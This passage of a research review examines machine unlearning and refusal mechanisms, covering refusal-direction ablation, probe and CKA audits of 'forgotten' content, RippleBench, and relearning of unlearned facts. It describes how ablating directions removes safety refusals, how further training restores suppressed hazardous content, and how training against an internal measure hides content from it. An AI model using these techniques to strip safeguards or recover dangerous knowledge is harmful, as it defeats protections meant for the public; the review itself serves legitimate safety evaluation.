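This holds only at the moment of the edit. Later layers process the altered hidden state and may change its component along $r$. For example, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, but removing either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

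$$\cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\lambda\right)=\cos\!\left(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\left(x^{(l)},\mu\right)=\cos\!\left(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\right).$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the ordinary hidden state and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the hidden state when the model runs with $\mu$ removed. Removing one direction must leave the other as strongly represented as before at every layer.

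Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusals. Each new direction had a weaker effect, but all did better than random directions. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual single direction. Removing several ordinary refusal directions from different layers gave no similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute separately.

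It doesn't follow that the model makes several separate decisions to refuse. Several signals could feed into one decision:

$$s(p)=\sum_k w_k\,\bigl(r_k\cdot h(p)\bigr)>\tau,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of direction $r_k$. Removing one signal would end only those refusals that depended on it to get past the threshold, and removing more would end more, as in the experiment. A cone in which every direction works is compatible with this formula too.

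To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know which prompts depend on which directions. If each direction served a different group of prompts, removing one would affect only its own group, and distance might again help predict which prompts are affected. If every prompt used all the directions in similar proportions, margins would matter more. Wollschläger and colleagues' results hint that prompts differ, because choosing the best of a few sampled directions for each prompt worked better than the same number of attempts with one direction. But they don't group the prompts by subject or distance. They also trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

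### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may refuse a harmless question because it lacks the information to answer. If such refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals, removing safety refusals could make the model more likely to invent facts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts.

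In each set of four prompts, one asks about something fictional or unverifiable, and another makes a similar request about something real but sensitive. Each of these has a control that the model should answer, with as few words changed as possible. For example, all four prompts might ask how to find a phone number, but for different people or organisations. The researchers kept only sets in which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, which makes for clean comparisons but leaves out borderline cases. Three of the models were standard chat models, and the other three were versions the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

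For each kind, they subtracted the average hidden state of the controls from that of the refused prompts. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most similar, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. The researchers also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them. This isn't additional evidence, because for two directions of length one with cosine $c$, that figure is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. It would be 0.71 even if the directions were at right angles.

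Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, provide a more informative test. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism, while knowledge refusals involve more that is specific to them.

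A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe learned to spot fictional or unsupported names, which usually appear in the knowledge prompts but not in their controls. This would explain why it was about 95% accurate on knowledge prompts but little better than chance on safety prompts. The safety probe can't rely on such names, so its success on knowledge refusals is the better evidence that the two kinds of refusal share something.

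The two kinds of refusal differed most in the last layers. When the researchers translated the common direction into words, it favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later, which resembles the shared core and specialised remainder in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They caution that the specialised part may not be a separate causal mechanism.

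Son and colleagues added the directions to hidden states, which increased refusals a lot in Llama and a little in Gemma. They didn't ablate the shared direction, so they don't show whether removing safety refusals would also remove knowledge refusals. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of safety refusals with refusals about missing abilities and unclear requests. In that comparison, ablating the curated safety direction ended three-quarters of the non-safety refusals in Qwen but only a quarter in Gemma.

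## The view that internal measures show what output tests miss

Some researchers value a hidden-state distance because it can differ from the results of behavioural tests, whereas this report has so far judged distances by how well they match behaviour. A behavioural test covers only the prompts its designers included, and a model can stop answering all of them while its hidden states still encode the content it was meant to unlearn. A prompt outside the test may then bring that content back. These researchers therefore treat the model's answers as weaker evidence than the distance.

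Content is suppressed if the model still encodes it but doesn't produce it when tested, and removed if the model no longer encodes it. A model's answers can look the same in both cases. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) lists several studies that recovered supposedly unlearned content from language models. However, most of the detailed measurements come from image classifiers, where the forgotten item is usually a whole class of pictures and retraining a model without it takes little compute.

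### Reading a forgotten class with a probe

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one or more classes. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden states, using pictures from every class, including the forgotten ones. If the probe can classify pictures from a forgotten class, the hidden states still separate that class from the others.

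One unlearning method retrains the model with random labels on the pictures it is meant to forget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the model's accuracy on the forgotten class from 94.0% to zero, but a probe still reached 92.5%. The model's accuracy collapsed within the first few training steps, while the probe's hardly changed throughout.

Gao and colleagues explain this through the output layer. In a well-trained classifier, the hidden states of class $k$ gather around their average $\mu_k$, and the output layer's weights for that class, $w_k$, point the same way. They prove that if the averages stay fixed, gradient ascent on class $k$ leads to

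$$w_k^{\text{new}}=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}\propto\alpha\,\mu_i+\beta\,\mu_k\quad(i\neq k),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The weights for the forgotten class now point directly away from its pictures, so the model never chooses that class. The proof assumes that the hidden states don't move, so it shows only that changing the output layer is enough.

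An experiment confirms this. When the random-label method could change only the output layer, accuracy on the forgotten class again fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than after training the whole network. The hidden states did not change, so any distance between the old and new states would be zero, even though the model no longer classified any examples of the forgotten class correctly.

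But a high probe score doesn't prove that the model retains information about the class. Gao and colleagues also retrained a model from scratch without the forgotten class, and a probe on it reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10. Features learned from other pictures are evidently good enough to separate a class that wasn't in the training data. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's probe reached 85.2% on a single forgotten class, higher than the probes on the original model (75.0%) and every unlearned model, so by this comparison the unlearned models had nothing left to remove.

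The other settings support the suppression account better. The six settings varied the dataset and the number of forgotten classes, and in four of them, probes on every unlearned model scored higher than a probe on the retrained model. The margin was sometimes small. With ten forgotten CIFAR-100 classes, the probe on the retrained model scored 60.9%, and those on the unlearned models scored 62.3% to 74.5%.

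Gao and colleagues tied each class's output weights to its average hidden state to force forgetting into the hidden states. With the random-label method on CIFAR-10, this lowered the probe's accuracy only from 92.5% to 85.7%, while raising the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class from zero to 80.7%. Another method did much better with the same change, with accuracies of 31.2% for the probe and 12.9% for the model.

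### Comparing with models that never saw the class

Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much unlearning changed it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested whether that change resembled the effect of never having seen the data. They also used image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class. They retrained ten models without that class and measured the CKA between each unlearned model and these ten on the forgotten pictures. The retrained models scored only about 0.80 against one another, so that is the target for an unlearned model.

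The table shows the methods that brought accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero without ruining the rest of the model. For the last column, Yong and colleagues trained models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes, or epochs, until accuracy on that class reached 90%.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | Relearned the class |
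|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% | 7 of 10 models, 44–48 epochs |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% | 3 of 3 runs, 4–5 epochs |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% | 0 of 3 runs |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% | 3 of 3 runs, 25–35 epochs |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 83.4% | not reported |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% | 2 of 3 runs, 15–16 epochs |

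Every method passes the output test, and none comes close to a CKA of 0.80. Yong and colleagues conclude that output tests overestimate forgetting. The relearning results for SSD and POUR-D are good evidence for this, though from only three runs each. Both methods had evidently left something useful for recognising the forgotten class, since their models regained it sooner than the retrained models and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained models.

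However, CKA is not a good measure of what survived. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.580 for similarity to the retrained models, and SCRUB and Amnesiac scored lower. Their low scores show that the pictures are arranged differently, which could as easily be due to damage as to memory. Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA and was the only method tested that never relearned the class. POUR-P had almost the highest CKA of the unlearned models, but also the highest probe accuracy. SCRUB nearly matched the retrained model on the probe and relearned the class fastest, but by the time it did, its accuracy on all other classes had fallen to zero.

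The probe figures also depend on how researchers train the probe or which class they remove. Yong and colleagues got 45.1% for a retrained model, while Gao and colleagues got 77.4% with the same dataset and type of network.

Yong and colleagues also prove that identical outputs don't guarantee identical hidden states. Suppose the output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, and some nonzero vector $z_0$ satisfies $Wz_0=0$. Let the unlearned model's states on the forgotten pictures be those of a retrained model plus $z_0$. Then

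$$W\bigl(h_{\text{retrained}}(x)+z_0\bigr)=W\,h_{\text{retrained}}(x),$$

so the outputs agree and the hidden states don't. The proof is correct, but the leftover $z_0$ can't affect any output unless somebody changes the output layer. CKA on the forgotten class, which ignores shared shifts, wouldn't detect it either.

They also measured spread more directly, by computing how far unlearning moved the average hidden state and comparing the direction with that of retraining. For SCRUB, the cosine was 0.93 on the forgotten class but −0.28 on the retained classes. SCRUB also moved the average state on the retained classes 4.6 times as far as retraining did. Accuracy on those classes was still 99.0%, so an ordinary test would have found no side effect. It's unclear whether a change that leaves accuracy intact matters, and even a separate retrained model had a cosine of only 0.54 on the retained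 classes.

#### Early layers look alike whatever was done

These comparisons used the last hidden states before the output. Yong and colleagues repeated them at three earlier points in the network and found a CKA of about 0.9 between a retrained model and almost every other model, including the original. The only exceptions were the models produced by two methods that had badly damaged the network. A high CKA in early layers therefore doesn't show whether a model has forgotten anything, and averaging over layers would hide the differences that appear at the end. Yong and colleagues treat this as a rough check because it used a single retrained model.

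In image networks, early layers mostly detect simple features that all classes share. The same caution applies to language models, whose early layers also changed little in the multilingual experiments.

### How much the hidden states should change

In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) worked on a larger scale, removing 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from an image classifier. In one experiment, the forgotten classes were those most similar to a separate set of bird pictures. A method called PL cut accuracy on them from 82.9% to 0.37%. The resulting model's CKA similarity to the original was 93.96 out of 100, while a model retrained without those classes scored 78.65. PL therefore changed the hidden states much less than retraining did.

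A separate measure estimates how much information about the forgotten labels remains in the hidden states, on a scale where the retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. PL scored 0.866, which also indicates suppression. This is stronger evidence than a high CKA with the original model alone, because the retrained model has a high CKA with it too.

Lee and colleagues treat a lower CKA as better without limit. With 100 randomly chosen classes, they present their method's score of 38.68 as a success, although the retrained model, which is the ideal result, scored 86.19. Their overall score is a harmonic mean of nine quantities, one of which is 100 minus CKA. Putting the retrained model's figures into their formula gives about 57, well below the 85.75 they report for their method. It is also below the 59.63 of a method that halved the model's accuracy on the classes it was meant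 to keep, and a measure of forgetting shouldn't rank the ideal result below that.

### Small residues in individual records

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, looked for traces of individual records. Their main tests used neither image classifiers nor language models but small networks trained on ten tables of data, on subjects such as income and heart disease. They removed a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records and compared each unlearned model with one retrained without them. Their main measure is

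$$M_2=\underset{x\in D_f}{\text{mean}}\,\cos\bigl(h_u(x),h_r(x)\bigr)-\underset{x\in D_r}{\text{median}}\,\cos\bigl(h_u(x),h_r(x)\bigr),$$

where $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the last hidden states of the unlearned and retrained models. A value of zero means that the forgotten records match the retrained model as well as the retained records do. The original and retrained models start from the same random parameters, which makes their coordinates roughly comparable.

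On average, four unlearning methods passed the output tests, which included an attack for guessing which records were in the training data. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10. But the gaps were only 0.0008 to 0.0047, and Cosma and Finke don't show that they create an exploitable risk when users see only the model's outputs.

Subtracting a median from a mean can also make $M_2$ negative even when forgotten and retained records behave alike, because a few badly matched records pull a group's mean below its median. Using the mean for both groups reduced the number of significant results from 12 to 3 on a simpler statistical test, and 5 of the 12 gaps changed sign. Cosma and Finke report that pairs of independently retrained models can produce a gap of zero, which partly answers the concern, but the result depends heavily on the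 choice between mean and median.

They also tested a language model trained on clinical notes to fill in missing words. A second measure, $M_2$, which needs no retrained model, showed little sign of memorised documents even before unlearning. After 5% of the documents were unlearned, $M_2$ was −0.048 for one method and +0.033 for another. These results don't help us decide whether chat models retain information that unlearning seems to have removed.

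### Audits of language models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a separate text decoder on each layer of an unlearned language model, using some of the forgotten answers, and tests whether these decoders can produce other forgotten answers. It attributes most of the apparent forgetting on three standard benchmarks to an output stage that no longer responds to content still present in the hidden states. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that simple linear classifiers can still detect forgotten data. It also finds that the amount of information shared by the models before and after unlearning correlates with how easily known attacks reconstruct the data.

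*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses CKA to compare a language model's hidden states before and after unlearning. Without a retrained model for reference, the comparison can't show how much the hidden states should have changed.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such a reference because they studied facts about fictitious authors, which researchers had added to a model in a separate round of training. They examined 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. For each model, they took questions that hinted at a forgotten author and that the model no longer answered. They then translated the model's hidden states at middle and late layers into words, using a linear approximation of what the remaining layers would do. They counted the content as accessible if part of the author's name was among the ten highest-ranked words at any of the layers and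 positions they checked.

If $A$ is the share of questions on which the content was accessible, the score is

$$J=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the content is no more accessible than in a reference model never trained on the authors, and 1 means that it is as accessible as before unlearning. In 85% of the models, the content was more accessible than in the reference model. The median score was 0.69, but scores varied widely by method: 0.00 for NPO, 0.88 for RMU and 1.00 for a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The last score is unsurprising, because a model can learn to decline a question without losing the answer.

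Song and colleagues then trained some of these models further on a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more fully, so the score measured something that output tests had missed. However, it couldn't identify which facts would return. This seriously limits its use for studying spread, which requires knowing which prompts are affected as well as which models are fragile.

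Training models directly to lower the score did reduce it, but the models recovered more of the forgotten content afterwards, because the training had hidden the content from the measure without removing it. RMU and circuit breaking also train hidden states, so a reassuring internal score after either method deserves some suspicion.

Low probe accuracy doesn't always mean that a model has lost the information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) fits a linear classifier, or probe, to the hidden states of several passages a language model has memorised and tests it on a memorised passage it hasn't seen. The probe worked in every model tested and continued to work after five published unlearning methods. When the researchers trained a model against the direction the probe uses, its accuracy fell below chance, although the two groups it was classifying remained separable. A two-way classifier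 that is wrong 90% of the time is still informative, because reversing its answers makes it right 90% of the time. An auditor who looks only for low accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that the information had been erased.

### Readable and usable information

The same paper reports that the direction the probe uses is causally separate from the mechanism that recites the passage. This is the main objection to probe audits, because a probe shows that a trained classifier can read the information, but the model itself may not use it.

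Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, measured the two separately in image classifiers that had learned shortcuts, such as judging a dog's size by whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. They tried several ways of breaking these associations, then trained probes to read the background from the hidden states. On the dog pictures, the accuracy of probes within each size class barely changed, from 95.1% after ordinary training to an average of 95.2% after the attempted fixes.

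To test whether the model could still use the background, they found the direction $u_c$ that separates the two backgrounds within class $c$, amplified each picture's component along it, and passed the result to the model's own output layer:

$$h'=h+\beta\,\bigl(u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\bigr)\,u_c .$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state of the class, and $\beta$ was usually 2. Accuracy on the combination of size and background that the model handled worst fell by 10.8 points for a training method designed to protect such groups, but by 45.8 points for an adapted version of SCRUB. Random directions lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Equally readable information was therefore much more usable in some models than in others.

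Lu and Ji also took a vulnerable model and retrained only its output layer, on both ordinary and amplified hidden states. The drop on the dog pictures shrank from 36.2 points to 4.4. The network below the output layer was unchanged, so the background was exactly as readable as before, but the model used it much less. On a set of face photographs, however, the same procedure cut the worst group's ordinary accuracy from 81.8% to 50.6%.

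The size of the drop isn't a perfect measure of usability. In a similar test with birds on land and water, the ordinary model dropped only 7.3 points, but it had started at 11.8% and couldn't fall much further. With one fix, the drop on the same pictures was only 9.2 points, even though mistakes that followed the background rose by 38.2 points. Lu and Ji also acknowledge that a small drop rules out only this way of restoring the shortcut.

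It is harder to tell whether a language model can use the content a probe finds than whether an image classifier can. An image classifier's last hidden state has only one output layer after it, while a hidden state halfway through a language model passes through many more layers, which combine it with information from the rest of the prompt. The model may therefore be able to use content on some other prompt even if it doesn't use it on the test prompts. The objection shows that a probe can't prove a risk, but it doesn't show that the content is harmless.

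The same distinction applies to refusal removal, after which a probe may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even though no refusals remain.

### When suppression is the goal

Yoon and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from using the word "unlearning" for several goals. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the original problem of approximately matching a model retrained without the forget set. They classify NPO as a way of suppressing outputs, RMU and circuit breaking as ways of scrambling hidden states, and training on refusals as a matter of policy. None of these methods is guaranteed to remove the influence of particular training data, so finding traces of that influence inside the model doesn't show that the method failed at its own task.

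Retraining may also be the wrong standard for safety. A model retrained without the forget set could still give the dangerous information in that set if it also appears elsewhere in the training data. A developer who wants the model to withhold that information would have to do more than retraining does. For harmful content, there is usually no retrained model to compare against, so there is no target value for CKA.

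Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the only aim is to control what users see. They don't think this is enough when the aim is to remove the data's influence or make forgetting survive later changes to the model. A broad behavioural test therefore addresses the main risk for a company that offers a model only through its own service. If the company releases the model's parameters, others can retrain the output layer or the whole network, which can make information that was readable but unused usable again.

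## The view that spread must be measured in behaviour at graded distances

If the model's answers are what matters, researchers can measure the spread directly by asking questions at increasing distances from the unlearned subject and counting how many more the model gets wrong than before unlearning. They then use distance only to order the questions, and can check from the answers whether a short distance means a large effect instead of assuming it.

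Evaluations of unlearning usually test models only on the forget set and a general exam. They leave out the subjects in between, where most of the unwanted losses probably are. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to cover those subjects, ordering them using the separate embedding model described earlier.

### From topics to a ripple curve

Let $U(\theta,c)$ be the share of questions about concept $c$ that model $\theta$ answers correctly. If $\theta'$ is the unlearned model, the loss on that concept is

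$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c).$$

If the original model answers 70% of questions about anthrax correctly and the unlearned one 50%, the loss is 20 points. The ripple effect is the average loss over all concepts $c'$ at distance $x$ from the target $c$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{c}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\mathcal{K}\,\mid\,d(c,c')=x}\;\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c').$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of concepts under test and $d$ is the chosen distance. Plotting this quantity against $x$ gives a ripple curve. The removal stayed local if the curve starts high and falls to zero, but the model is damaged in general if the curve stays high everywhere.

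To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct seed topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles. Claude then extracted facts from every article and used them to write five four-option multiple-choice questions, giving 352,961 different questions in total. For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include other flu viruses, those ranked from about 100 to 250 cover virology more broadly, and those beyond 500 include lists of films.

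The published curves pool all the seed topics, so a question near one topic and far from another counts at both distances, and each question appears nearly eight times on average. Pooling probably makes the curves flatter than they should be, because the models unlearned a whole field at once. A question about smallpox is close to the target even when it is far from the seed topic on nerve agents. Using each question's distance to its nearest seed topic would avoid the problem. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but chose the average for simplicity.

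They also paid 61 crowd workers for about 5,200 answers to check the pipeline. When one of two articles was among the ten nearest to a topic and the other was far away, workers picked the nearer one 85 to 97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance, so broad bands of distance are more trustworthy than exact ranks. On the biology questions, workers scored 75.8% with the extracted facts and 47.6% without them. Most of the biology was too specialised for the workers, so the researchers gave them only questions that Claude had classed as easy. The check is therefore weak evidence about the harder questions.

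### Eight ways of unlearning biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the unlearned models for *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, using 1,600 excerpts from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 excerpts from Wikipedia as the retain set.

The methods include RMU, circuit breaking and RMU+LAT, a version of RMU that disturbs the hidden states during training. GradDiff makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable. RepNoise pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards random noise, and PB&J removes chosen directions from those states. ELM trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, and TAR is designed to make the removal hard to reverse.

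The table gives Che and colleagues' scores for the best version from each method. MMLU is a general multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench rates longer written answers, here with a maximum score of 1.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 64% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 60% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 0.71 |
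| ELM | 24% | 59% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 61% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 0.78 |

On RippleBench, all eight methods lowered accuracy most near the target, and accuracy recovered with distance for nearly all of them. The recovery was smooth for ELM, and accuracy on distant topics stayed close to the original for circuit breaking and PB&J. GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance, but MT-Bench scores show that the models they produced could barely write, so their curves mostly reflect general damage.

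Methods that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to remove more far from it. The curve depends on when training stops. Across eight successive versions of each model, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, while with ELM it fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and with RMU on Zephyr. Each method's loss curves were nearly identical across models, so they conclude that the ripple is a property of the method rather than the model. The evidence covers only two of the eight methods, and since Zephyr is a further-trained Mistral, the four model families are really three. The result is still in some tension with the refusal experiments by Mushtaq and colleagues, in which Mistral and Qwen lost quite different refusals after similar training. It is compatible with the closeness view only if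 these models arrange biology topics in much the same way. They may well, but RippleBench doesn't measure their hidden states.

### The gap next to the benchmark

Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy on the nearest RippleBench questions stayed much higher than on WMDP itself. They give two possible reasons. The methods may suppress particular phrasings rather than the underlying concepts, and some neighbours share only a word with the target, such as "mole", which has different meanings in chemistry and zoology.

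Rinberg and colleagues plot this gap in an appendix but don't state its size, although they promise a quantitative breakdown in the main text. The other evidence allows only a rough estimate. On an earlier version of the benchmark, with 49,247 questions, they reported that GradDiff and TAR dropped most on the seed topics, to over 25% below the original model. On WMDP the same two methods lost 45 and 42 percentage points. The gap also looks much smaller when they plot accuracy against cosine instead of rank, because rank exaggerates small differences between close neighbours.

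The gap also compares raw scores from two different tests, which is risky. In RippleBench, the right answer is C 44.1% of the time and D only 8.1%. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would score 44%, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Rinberg and colleagues note this imbalance but argue that it can't affect the losses, because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions. This argument holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model picks when it is unsure.

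They also argue that the crowd workers' results rule out a fault in the benchmark, since question quality didn't decline with distance. But that check compared RippleBench questions only with one another, not with WMDP questions, which is the comparison that matters for the gap.

Che and colleagues trained the models on biology papers and not on WMDP questions, so the models can't have unlearned only the exact test items. The suppression of particular phrasings is a better explanation, but it doesn't fit every model. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained with RepNoise scored between 24.5% and 26.8% on reworded WMDP biology questions, about the same as on the originals.

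Another possible explanation is that the retain set consists of Wikipedia text, which is also the source of all RippleBench's questions. Training therefore encouraged the models to stay the same on the kind of text the test is drawn from. Repeating the experiment with a retain set from another source would show how much this matters.

It's also unclear whether the gap is a problem. A question about which organisms a family of viruses infects is harmless, and a developer would want the model to keep answering it. High accuracy on topics near the target is a failure only where the neighbouring facts are dangerous, and RippleBench doesn't separate dangerous facts from harmless ones.

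In the earlier version, the researchers concluded that losses tracked a topic's presence in WMDP more closely than its distance. In the later version, which had seven times as many questions, they described a gradual recovery. Both descriptions may be partly right, since losses could fall sharply at the edge of the benchmark and then gradually beyond it.

### Why harmful requests seem to behave differently

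The broad transfer that Zhang and colleagues found for harmful requests conflicts much less with the biology result when we compare similar test sets. Their unseen questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions. The nearest equivalent in biology is WMDP itself, whose questions the models hadn't trained on either, and accuracy there also fell almost to chance. RippleBench's questions are more like the harmless questions on related subjects, nearly all of which Zhang and colleagues' Llama model still answered. In both studies, the removal affected unseen questions of the targeted kind much more than harmless questions on related subjects.

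The choice of method can't explain the remaining conflict, because both studies include RMU and circuit breaking. But the studies differ in what they scored, what they trained on and how they judged closeness.

#### Facts or compliance

RippleBench scores whether a model can pick the right fact from four options, while Zhang and colleagues scored whether a model wrote a harmful answer. A model can stop writing an answer and still recognise it. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* tests this by asking about the same facts in several formats. After a model was trained on refusals to questions about famous people, the probability of the right answer fell by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore miss most of the change.

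The format can therefore make the same removal look broad or negligible. But it can't explain the gap between WMDP and RippleBench, since both are multiple choice. No one has shown, either, that format matters as much for harmful requests as for facts about celebrities.

#### Topic text or harmful replies

Che and colleagues trained on scientific text about a subject, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on harmful replies and, for their own method, written refusals. In the experiment on famous people, gradient ascent on ordinary text lowered the probability of the right answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. The effect was less than half as large on multiple choice, but it still carried over better than the effect of training on refusals. Zhang and colleagues' model might therefore do quite well on a multiple-choice test of the knowledge it refuses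 to write down.

How far unlearning spreads also depends on the order of the model's earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on a refusal and two wordings of an unsafe reply, in different orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording became less likely after some orders but not after others. A separate embedding model could not predict this difference, because the two wordings were always the same and it would put them at the same distance each time. The model's own hidden states might predict it, because they depend on its training history.

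#### Distance in whose representation

Theft and bomb-making are different subjects, so an embedding model trained on topics would place them far apart. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers form one group in the hidden states of the model they unlearned. A removal that spreads from theft to bomb-making could be long-range by RippleBench's measure but short-range when measured in those hidden states.

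This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured both distances on the same prompts. *PrivUn* (2026), which studies the unlearning of personal details, offers some indirect support. It finds that the effect reaches related people's data without following obvious links such as social networks. When 5% of the data from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron was unlearned, one kind of extraction attempt recovered less than 1% of the details from both the targeted records and associated records that weren't targeted. Another kind recovered many details from both. Relatedness as a person would define it was a poor guide to how far the unlearning spread, and its apparent reach depended on the test.

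Researchers have tested how scoring and training format matter for facts about famous people, and how training history matters for harmful replies, but they have not tested how the choice of distance measure matters. A fairly simple experiment could test all of these together by unlearning the same hazardous subject from two copies of a model, using topic text for one and harmful replies for the other. It would then test both copies on multiple-choice questions and open requests, ordered by distance once with the embedding model and once with the original model's hidden states.

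### Same topic or same sentence form

RippleBench orders its questions by topic and gives them all the same format, so it can show how losses vary with topic but not whether form matters more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of topic and form on relearning, in which an unlearned model recovers lost content after further training on other, harmless data.

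In their main experiment, a Llama model had to unlearn ten of 200 fictitious authors. The researchers tested it by giving details such as a forgotten author's place and date of birth and asking for the full name. They then trained the model further on either other questions about the same authors, such as what genre they wrote in, or full-name questions in the same form about different authors.

They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another:

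$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and $|s|$ is the length of string $s$. The same-form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the same-topic set 0.23.

In one comparison, training on the same-topic set brought back none of the forgotten names, while training on the same-form set brought back 80% at its peak and 70% by the end. A model retrained without the ten authors recovered no names after training on either set, so the names must have survived in the unlearned model. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

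In a test on Harry Potter trivia, the same-topic text restored little, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Questions about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, written in the same form as the test questions, restored much more, sometimes to the original level or above.

#### What returned with the form

Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the stock wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name that follows. Unlearning suppressed the stock wording much more than the name. When they supplied that wording, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. Further training on questions of the same form restores the wording, and the model then produces the name. This doesn't always happen with harmful answers. Supplying the opening did not get Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models to produce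 them.

However, the name questions shared a kind of fact as well as a form, and their answers trained the model to produce a name from a description. The same-topic questions already contained the author's name and asked for something else. The model may have regained a general ability to answer that kind of name question. The Harry Potter test has the same problem, because a question about Frodo's birthday matches one about Harry's in both form and kind of fact.

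In a third test, the researchers replaced the important words in a biochemistry text with unrelated ones, and training on the resulting nonsense still restored the forgotten facts. But they left in the names of the enzymes the text was about, so the nonsense shared some of the topic as well as the form, and the test doesn't settle whether the form alone was enough.

Their reanalysis of an earlier benchmark gives stronger evidence against topic as the driver of relearning than for form. The benchmark's original results were attributed to topic, but its datasets differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. With equal training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter part, meaningless Latin filler produced about as much relearning as text about wizards. The form scores of all three datasets in that part were between 0.177 and 0.189,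 too close to explain much, so some of the recovery may come from almost any further training.

#### From return to spread

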